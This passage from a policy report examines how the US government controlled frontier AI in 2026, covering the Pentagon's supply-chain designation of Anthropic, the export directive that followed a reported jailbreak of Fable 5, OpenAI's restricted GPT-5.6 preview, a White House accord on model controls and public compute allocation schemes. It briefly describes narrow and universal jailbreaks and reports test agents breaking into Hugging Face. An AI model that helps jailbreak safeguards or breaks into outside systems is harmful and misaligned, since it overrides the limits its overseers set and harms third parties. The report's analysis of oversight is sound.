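| Next step | Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected an appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Lin, in California, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the 2010 law's definition, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. The government's own conduct counted heavily against it, because Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days before he declared Anthropic a threat, and officials were later discussing how to use Mythos.

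Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she noted that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose its AI vendor. So Anthropic won protection from punishment, but not the right to sell Claude to the Pentagon on its own terms.

The appeals court in Washington deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explained that for the time being Anthropic could not work on defence contracts but could still serve other agencies, and contractors could use Claude for anything except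 Pentagon work.

In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the department considered necessary and authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found "ample support" for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, and its history as concerned with hostile states. She thought it did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

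In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) sided with Henderson's approach, objecting that the majority relied on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that other contractors now have trouble working out which refusals are risky for them. A supplier that insists on a clause the department dislikes now has to consider whether the department will treat it as a security risk.

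On 20 November, before the full court had decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence, but the dissent makes a rehearing more likely than usual.

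In early December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law still stands, but the one under the 2010 law does not. The dispute now matters less to the Pentagon. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month, Constantin reports. A win for Anthropic would clear its name and reopen the market, but wouldn't oblige the department to buy from it again.

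### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can summon a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes this argument, and adds that a vendor that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it puts operations at risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute, which is close to Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. Anthropic's supporters there included retired senior officers, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google.

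Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael remembers correctly, an officer who needed an exception during an attack would have had to ask a supplier for permission.

The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary because laws or military policies already covered both uses. That argument partly helps Anthropic, since a department that doesn't intend to do something gives up little by promising not to. But the department would no longer be the only judge of what counts as mass surveillance, because the company could accuse it of breaking the contract.

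Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" covers a lot and can change. American law limits collecting private information more tightly than analysing what the government already holds or can buy. An agency can buy location records from a data broker that it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company, and a capable model can combine such records into profiles of nearly everyone. The department can also rewrite the directive that contains its main rules on autonomous weapons. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore agrees to whatever becomes lawful later, including uses the buyer permits by changing its own rules.

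The objection to autonomous weapons also rests on a claim about how well the model works. A company that thinks its model will misidentify targets has the same reason to refuse as an aircraft maker that thinks a wing will crack, and it usually knows more about the flaw than the buyer does. The Pentagon already evaluates each Claude model before using it, so tests could settle that disagreement, and the company could end its refusal when a model passed. Surveillance becomes more troubling as the model gets better at it, so tests could not settle the objection to that use.

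A seller can veto a government's use of AI only when nobody else can supply something comparable. The Pentagon had willing alternatives, so Anthropic never had much of a veto. Its refusal changed which company's model did the work and may not have prevented a single use. Anthropic had more leverage with Mythos, which was harder to replace than Claude Gov. In May the administration was defending the designation in court while trying to work out how to adopt Mythos against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

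According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June addressed the shut-off risk more directly by barring vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves first. Such a rule protects an operation in progress and leaves a company free to decline the next contract. Before designating Anthropic, Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives his department had considered.

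### Priority ratings

Hegseth's alternative threat was to use the Defense Production Act, which would have forced Anthropic to remain a supplier. The 1950 Act lets the president require companies to accept orders that serve national defence and to fill them before other orders. It defines national defence broadly enough to include energy and disaster response.

The government does this by putting a priority rating on an order, either DO or the higher DX. A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it can't reject one just because it has already promised the capacity to an unrated customer. It has to postpone that customer's work if it can't otherwise deliver on time. DX orders go before DO orders, and between two orders with the same rating, the one due first goes first. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for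 computing time could also move a data centre up the queue for chips.

Under the Defense Production Act, the government pays for what it orders, and the supplier may not charge it more than it charges comparable customers. The Act also shields the supplier from liability to customers whose orders it delays to fill the government's. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 priority-rated orders a year, mostly for ordinary military equipment, so most attract no attention.

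An order for GPU-hours would fit this system fairly easily, because the Act covers services as well as goods and a cloud company sells much the same computing time to everyone. An order for Claude without its usage limits would be harder to fit. Suppliers may reject a rated order if the buyer won't accept their regular terms of sale, or if it is for something they don't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms. The Pentagon could have answered that the policy was only a promise and had no effect on how Claude Gov worked, so Claude Gov without it was the same product. The government dropped the threat, so no court had to choose between these arguments.

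A supplier may also refuse a rated order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A laboratory might use this exception to withhold an unreleased model, even if the government could demand the models it sells.

The government had already used the Act on AI companies, but only to get information. In October 2023 President Biden relied on it in an order requiring companies to report on their training of the largest models, the results of safety tests and their biggest computing clusters. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Hegseth threatened to go much further by using the Act to override a company's decision about what its model may do.

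### The ministry goes first

Suppose the invented defence ministry puts a rating on its order for 50,000 GPU-hours, and the pool's owner sells the rest to the highest bidders. The ministry takes half the pool. The drug company bids $8 an hour and gets all 40,000 hours it wants. The security firm bids $5 and gets the remaining 10,000 hours, though it wanted 30,000. That leaves nothing for the virologists and the Kenyan group.

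The ministry would have received 30,000 hours on price alone, because the drug company and the security firm outbid it. The rating moves 20,000 hours from the search for flaws in hospital software to intelligence analysis, which had the lowest merit score of the five. If the ministry pays its own bid of $3, the owner also loses $40,000 in revenue. The drug company loses nothing, and the two poorest applicants would have received no hours anyway. The hours come from whichever buyer ranked just above the ministry on price, and nobody decided that the ministry's analysis should take them from hospital software.

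Ratings also become less effective as more agencies use them. If the health ministry rated the virologists' order too, 70,000 hours would go to rated orders, the drug company would get the remaining 30,000, and the security firm would get none. If rated orders filled the whole pool, the owner would have to rank them by rating level and delivery date, neither of which measures how much the work matters.

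### What elections and budgets contribute

A government that buys AI has a democratic claim, which a laboratory lacks, to choose the system's tasks. Officials who answer to an elected president make the choice, and an elected legislature approves the money. In ordinary procurement, a company that loses a contract can also challenge the award. If the Kenyan group loses its hours to a ministry's order, at least the order came from a public institution that must justify its spending.

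Voters and legislatures have less control over government AI contracts than it first appears. Few people vote based on an AI contract, and the people most exposed to military intelligence work often have no vote in the country doing it. That would include the Kenyan researchers if the ministry is a foreign one. Legislatures exercise control through spending, so a deal priced at a dollar per agency gives them almost nothing to approve or refuse. OpenAI's $200 million award in 2025 was an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most procurement rules. Agencies use these agreements to move quickly, but doing so removes some of the procedures that let rivals object.

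Classified tasks have to stay secret, but the terms of use could often be public. Outsiders know what the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic largely because the talks collapsed and the emails became evidence in a lawsuit. If Anthropic had signed in February, the public might still not know that the two sides had argued about mass surveillance. Secrecy also makes limits on use hard to enforce. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude, so only the Pentagon's own lawyers, inspectors and whistleblowers, or the congressional committees that oversee it, could have noticed a breach.

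A department that relies on one vendor has reason to fear that vendor's conditions, and is more tempted to coerce the vendor than a department that can switch. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, which suggests how hard it is to replace a model once staff have built their work around it. Using several vendors reduces the fear, but it also lets a department give each sensitive task to whichever company sets the fewest conditions, so companies that want the work have an incentive to drop theirs.

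In Europe, Anthropic's dispute would probably have ended as a failed negotiation. Constantin argues that a European laboratory that refused a military use would rely on its contract alone, because the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The laboratory would have no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. The French company Mistral has been building defence models under these conditions. A European laboratory has less to fear from a government that dislikes its terms, but a dispute would also leave less of a public record than Anthropic's lawsuits did.

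Congress could settle the dispute over the two uses by law. If it banned AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would apply to every vendor's model, so a department could no longer avoid one company's refusal by hiring another. If it expressly allowed such surveillance, Anthropic could still decline to take part, but it could no longer argue that legislators had never considered the question.

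## How governments control who may use a model

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned what one customer could do with Claude, and most other customers kept access throughout. In June 2026 the US government began to intervene in who could use a model at all. Over the next six months it used several measures, which differed in legal force and in how much outsiders learned about them.

| Date (2026) | Instrument | Who lost access | Outcome |
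|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Export control directive to Anthropic | Foreign nationals on paper, every customer in practice | Lifted on 30 June |
| Late June | White House request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 partners | General release on 9 July |
| From July | Reported government approval of partner lists | Companies left off the lists | The White House denies giving approvals |
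| 19 November | Licence rule for AI chips abroad | Chinese companies that rent computing power | In force |

### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to selected partners a few days earlier.

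Export controls normally stop a company from sending sensitive goods or know-how abroad. They also apply within the United States, because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen there as an export to that person's country. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model.

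The directive was aimed at foreigners, and CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that it didn't order a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, because it saw no other way to comply at once. An AI company seldom knows its users' citizenship, and many of them never visit its website because they use its model through other software, such as a sales tool or a coding program.

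According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific reason for the directive. The company understood from conversations that officials had learned of a jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

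Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which make a model give some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which work for a wide range of the requests its safeguards block. Testers inside and outside the company, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic suspects that no developer can prevent narrow ones, and argued that recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

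That argument is sound but incomplete, because a test that every model fails can't separate dangerous models from safe ones. A better test would measure how much a jailbroken model adds to what people can already do with other models. The government could have replied that Fable was a special case. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from the public, so a full jailbreak of Fable would have released the abilities Anthropic was withholding, and the company expects that somebody will eventually find universal jailbreaks. Whether this jailbreak was a step toward a universal one depends on evidence that the government gave Anthropic only orally.

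### Access returns in stages

Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. In the letter he credited Anthropic with working on the risks and committing to develop standards for future models, according to *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* (Edwards, 2026). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and Quartz put their number at roughly 100.

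Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed off. This makes sense if officials had moved from judging the model to judging its users, since a known electricity company with Mythos may well be safer than an unknown person with Fable. But it also meant the Commerce Department was now deciding which organisations could use a commercial product, a choice Anthropic had made on its own in April.

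The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable back the next day, after 18 days in which it could not offer the model to anyone (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, MeriTalk reported.

Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's designation, but it negotiated over this order, which it called a misunderstanding. A lawsuit would have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Courts are also slow compared with a product launch. Even the first, provisional ruling in the Pentagon case took 17 days, almost as long as the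 whole Fable episode.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while the Fable order was in force. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit the release to a small set of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

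Neither office has the power to license a product. OpenAI complied anyway, and on 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, to about 20 partners (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*).

Accounts differ on how far the government chose those partners. The Associated Press reported that only customers approved by the administration would have access (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI may still have been free to ignore any objections, but nothing suggests that it did.

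OpenAI publicly objected, saying this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from, among others, "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them", according to The Decoder. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. Companies and agencies send in the vulnerabilities they find, and the programme checks them, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the repairs. The official announcement (White House, 2026) doesn't mention approving anyone's access to a model.

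CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was deciding which companies and agencies could use new frontier models. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approvals. The two companies had chosen the members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak themselves, but new members would need the government's agreement, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

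A White House official denied that the administration approves releases by private companies. The official said the companies' dealings with the administration are voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The two accounts are closer than they look. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, had already invited developers to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. The accounts differ on who decides when a company and the government disagree about a partner. CNBC's sources say the government does. The official's statement implies that the company does and could add the partner and release the model anyway, though after June a company considering that would have had the Fable order in mind.

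Later reporting supports at least part of CNBC's account. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of a government "trusted partner" programme as among the most sought-after in corporate America, although companies did not know how to join. This suggests that the government has some role in the list, but it doesn't show whether officials have vetoed a company that a laboratory wanted to include.

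### Review before release

The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also set up a review of new models. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, decides with the help of classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together.

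The 30-day period in the order comes before a model's release to partners, though press accounts often describe it as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves. A May draft had allowed 90 days of government access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 (BGR (2026)).

Taking part is voluntary. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or any requirement to get permission before a release. As is standard in executive orders, it also gives nobody a right they could enforce in court, so a hospital group that officials leave off the partner list has no legal claim under it. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, called the order voluntary in form but noted how much government machinery it builds.

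Officials worked out the details within their 60-day deadline. On 4 August they went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, but they had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

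Some of its contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models (those whose owners don't release the file) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Leaving out open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in an evening, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so a check before release matters more for open models. The government may have left them out for practical reasons, since the leading open models are Chinese and their developers have little reason to volunteer for an NSA test.

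There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. That argument doesn't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners or the steps in a review. Twenty-eight organisations made roughly this distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that some portions of the framework might have to stay confidential but asked for its standards, structure and operating details to be made public.

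They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could favour them. Those companies can discuss the rules with the officials who apply them, while a small laboratory that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to take part.

### The September accord

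On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI). OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

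1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open that later laws might. Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In early December the White House set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to have internal teams and outside auditors, with minimum standards for the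 controls due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The accord covers how a company supervises its models but not who may use them. That gap is easy to defend because the two kinds of control address different dangers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed similar incidents of its own. A list of approved customers could not have prevented any of these incidents, since no customer was involved. The accord's first layer is meant to prevent such incidents, but it relies on the companies to enforce it on themselves.

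### What Congress could change

Three proposals in Congress would give these decisions a legal basis, but none had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

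| Proposal | What it adds | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator, to stop a release |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The company, to obtain permission |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | The regulator, with its own staff on site |

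The last column matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. If officials have not yet assessed a model, it stays unreleased under Schiff's bill but can be released under Trahan's. The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious and would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Any of the three would replace a letter sent on a Friday evening with a decision by a named body under a published law. This is close to what Anthropic asked for in June, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But blocking a model is a different decision from choosing its users, and unless a law also covered partner lists, officials could continue to influence those by request.

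### Chips, and the rules of other governments

Chinese laboratories that could not import certain Nvidia chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, American law has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

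*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. The rule depends on who the customer is, not on what they are working on, which a data centre operator can hardly see. A Chinese hospital chain renting enough chips to study tuberculosis would need the same licence as a laboratory training a rival to GPT-6. Data centre owners can at least read the rule before they sign a contract, which Anthropic's customers could not do in June.

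The European Union relies on a published law, the AI Act. Since 2 August the Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. A restriction would apply to everyone in the European market, regardless of nationality.

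In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could therefore still use a restricted Chinese model running on servers in China. By contrast, the June directive stopped foreigners from using a model that never left Anthropic's control.

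### Dangerous models and public authority

The economic case for public control is that a company collects the revenue from a release but bears only a small part of the damage if a customer uses the model to attack hospitals. It therefore has reason to release sooner than the public would want, especially when a rival is about to release. Officials can take everyone's losses into account, they answer to an elected president, and they may know about attackers' plans from intelligence that no company has. Before June, two companies decided which of the world's banks and software makers got the strongest hacking tools first.

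Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block a release, so the dispute is mostly about procedure. The interventions were also short. A bank that waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 lost little, and the delay would have been very valuable if it had prevented one serious attack, though nobody has shown that it did.

The government's worry about safeguards looks somewhat more justified now than it did in June. In November, Amodei paused new releases until Anthropic's misuse filters improve. The pause shows that a laboratory's assurances about its safeguards may not hold for long, though it doesn't show that Fable's filters were too weak.

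The lack of reasons is a practical defect because Anthropic couldn't repair a weakness that officials hadn't described, and other companies couldn't check their own models for it. Officials may have feared that a written description would leak and teach attackers the method. They could have sent the details in confidence to a few of Anthropic's engineers, but the company's account suggests that by that evening they had offered only a verbal description.

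A short government order is very hard to appeal because it ends before a judge can rule. A government request is even harder to challenge because there is no order to appeal. A cyber defence firm that OpenAI left out of the GPT-5.6 preview could have complained to OpenAI, but OpenAI would have pointed to the government, which says that the companies make these decisions.

Allies had particular cause to complain. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, yet the directive barred British citizens from the model along with Russians and Iranians. Exempting citizens of allied countries would have made the rule harder to draft quickly, but the government had known about Mythos since April. In August, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that allied governments were also waiting to learn how the framework would work. If a country's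 banks can lose a model overnight because of a letter they will never see, they have good reason to build on another country's model, or on an open one that nobody can switch off.

By July they had a stronger alternative. On the day of CNBC's report, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks wrote of the restrictions, "This is how you lose the AI race." One benchmark doesn't show that Kimi K3 is as good at finding software flaws, the ability that worried officials. Still, the chip rule would make access controls at home more useful by slowing Moonshot down.

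Whether OpenAI's 13-day delay was voluntary depends partly on what the company risked by refusing the request. Suppose a refusal could have led to an order like Anthropic's, lasting 18 days. Accepting the delay would then mean fewer expected days of lost sales if the chance of such an order was above 72% (13 divided by 18). For a 90-day shutdown, a 14% chance would be enough. The Fable order had no end date when it arrived, so a company in late June could reasonably have feared the longer shutdown. An order also cuts off customers who have already built the model into their work, which is worse than making them wait.

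Some of OpenAI's cooperation clearly had other motives. Axios' source said the company began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew Fable, and a laboratory that has just built a powerful hacking tool may want the NSA to look at it. But officials could easily have made the choice freer by promising in writing not to issue an export order against a company for declining a request.

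### The Kenyan group is barred

Suppose the pool's owner in the invented case is American and receives an order worded like the one of 12 June. The Kenyan university group would be excluded, although it has the highest merit score of the five applicants and wants to work on tuberculosis, which is unrelated to the government's concern about hacking. The other four applicants want 140,000 GPU-hours in total. If their requests were all cut by the same proportion, the defence ministry, assuming it is the American one, would get 35,714 hours instead of 27,778, and the drug company would get 28,571 instead of 22,222.

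That assumes the owner can tell who is foreign. The drug company and the virology laboratory probably employ scientists from a dozen countries. If the owner can't separate the foreign scientists from their American colleagues by the deadline, it has to do what Anthropic did and leave all 100,000 hours unused.

A list of approved partners would put some of the hours back into use. If officials approve only the security firm and the ministry, those two get all 80,000 hours they asked for. The remaining 20,000 sit idle or run an older model, even though the three applicants not on the list want 100,000. The owner's allocation rule was meant to manage a shortage, but the approved partners want fewer hours than are available.

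The Kenyan group could ask an American university to apply in its place, but the group's own researchers still couldn't use the model. Under the June wording, a Kenyan doctoral student working on the project in Boston couldn't use it either.

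## How public research bodies award computing time

An order like the one of June 2026 would bar the Kenyan tuberculosis group from an American company's model, but the group could still apply for time on an American government supercomputer through INCITE, a Department of Energy programme open to researchers from any country. INCITE is one of several public schemes that award computing time by merit review, and most of them are free for academics.

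### From call to report at INCITE

INCITE took applications for 2027 between 8 April and 15 June 2026. Each team writes up to 15 pages, and INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* suggests about four on why the research matters, six on goals and milestones, and five on the computing. Teams may not include letters of support.

Staff at Argonne and Oak Ridge, the national laboratories that run the machines, check whether the team can use the computer it wants. They ask for performance measurements from the program the team will actually run. They also expect a typical project to need at least about a fifth of some part of the machine, such as its processors or memory. A team without measurements can first request a small amount of time, which the computing centres' directors award at their discretion.

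Panels of international experts, one for each discipline, judge each proposal's scientific merit, method, team and the size of its request, giving the most weight to potential impact. A committee of the centres' directors and senior managers then uses the panels' rankings and the technical results to make the awards, deciding how far down each list to go.

For 2026 the INCITE committee received 143 proposals and funded 75 (52%). INCITE sets aside a tenth of its computing time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, and 14 projects received time this way. If they shared the whole tenth, their average award was about half that of the other projects.

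Awards normally range from 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, or 2 million to 8 million GPU-hours on Frontier. Rommie Amaro of the University of California, San Diego, received 1.2 million node-hours on Frontier to study a protein on the surface of HIV. Her award is about 49 times the whole pool in the invented case.

Every institution on a winning team has to sign a user agreement, and a slow legal department can put the award at risk. The team reports to INCITE every quarter and at the end of the year. If the award runs for several years, reviewers check annually whether the team has met its milestones and whether the project has changed.

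The process is slow. INCITE (2026) planned to notify applicants in November and start the awards on 1 February 2027, seven and a half months after the application deadline. OpenAI ran and published its October mathematics project before INCITE's applicants had an answer.

In the invented case, a merit ranking puts the Kenyan group's tuberculosis work first, which none of the mechanisms described earlier did. The group gets its full 40,000 hours, the virologists get 20,000 and the security firm gets 30,000. The drug company gets the remaining 10,000, a quarter of what it wanted, and the defence ministry gets nothing.

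However, the real INCITE would probably send the Kenyan group elsewhere. The group's 40,000 GPU-hours equal 10,000 node-hours on Frontier, at most a tenth of the size below which INCITE starts to consider a request too small. The Department of Energy has other programmes for smaller projects, but the group would have to submit a new application.

### British applicants review one another

Britain awards time much faster and has the applicants do most of the reviewing. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of public computers for AI work. The most powerful is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the agency that distributes most of the government's research money.

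In summer 2026 the *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. Projects could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, so the pool could serve 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. Applicants had to be based in Britain. A university project needed a leader employed at lecturer level or equivalent, which kept many junior researchers from leading one.

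UKRI staff first check that a proposal is eligible and on a relevant subject. Each applicant then reviews up to five other proposals, a method called distributed peer review. If everybody reviews five, every proposal gets about five reviews, and UKRI doesn't have to recruit a panel. The astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari proposed a version of this in 2009 for observatories whose panels couldn't read all the requests for telescope time.

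Applicants who review each other's proposals have a reason to mark their rivals down. To prevent this, UKRI sorts proposals into pools, each with its own budget of hours, so that applicants' scores don't affect how their own proposals rank. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), UKRI also rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the review deadline or misuses the system, for example by consistently giving poor scores without grounds.

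Reviewers have three to four weeks. They give each proposal one to five stars and should write at least 250 words, which UKRI passes on to the applicant unedited. A rejected team can see what its reviewers disliked. OpenAI gave much less information to the security researchers who failed its identity check.

The reviewers judge how well a project fits the government's priority areas, how ambitious it is, how it handles ethical questions, and whether the team has used GPUs before and now needs more. Asking about earlier GPU use is a sensible way to avoid wasting computing time, but it favours people who have already had access to GPUs.

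UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets hours first, with a partial lottery if there aren't enough for everyone in it. The middle tier competes for whatever remains, again partly by lottery, and the bottom tier gets nothing. Staff from UKRI and the science ministry make the final decision. Bids closed on 17 July and the first projects could start on 24 August.

British subsidy law makes companies pay part of the cost of their projects. A small firm that receives computing time worth £70,000 for a feasibility study needs a project costing at least £100,000 and must pay the other £30,000 itself. Universities are exempt. The government can pause anyone's access to make room for urgent national needs, a power that resembles an American priority rating, but UKRI promises as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling.

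### Schemes for smaller requests, and for models

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) combines publicly funded computers with contributions from companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and about 900 research teams and educators used it in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre that will turn the pilot into a permanent service (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

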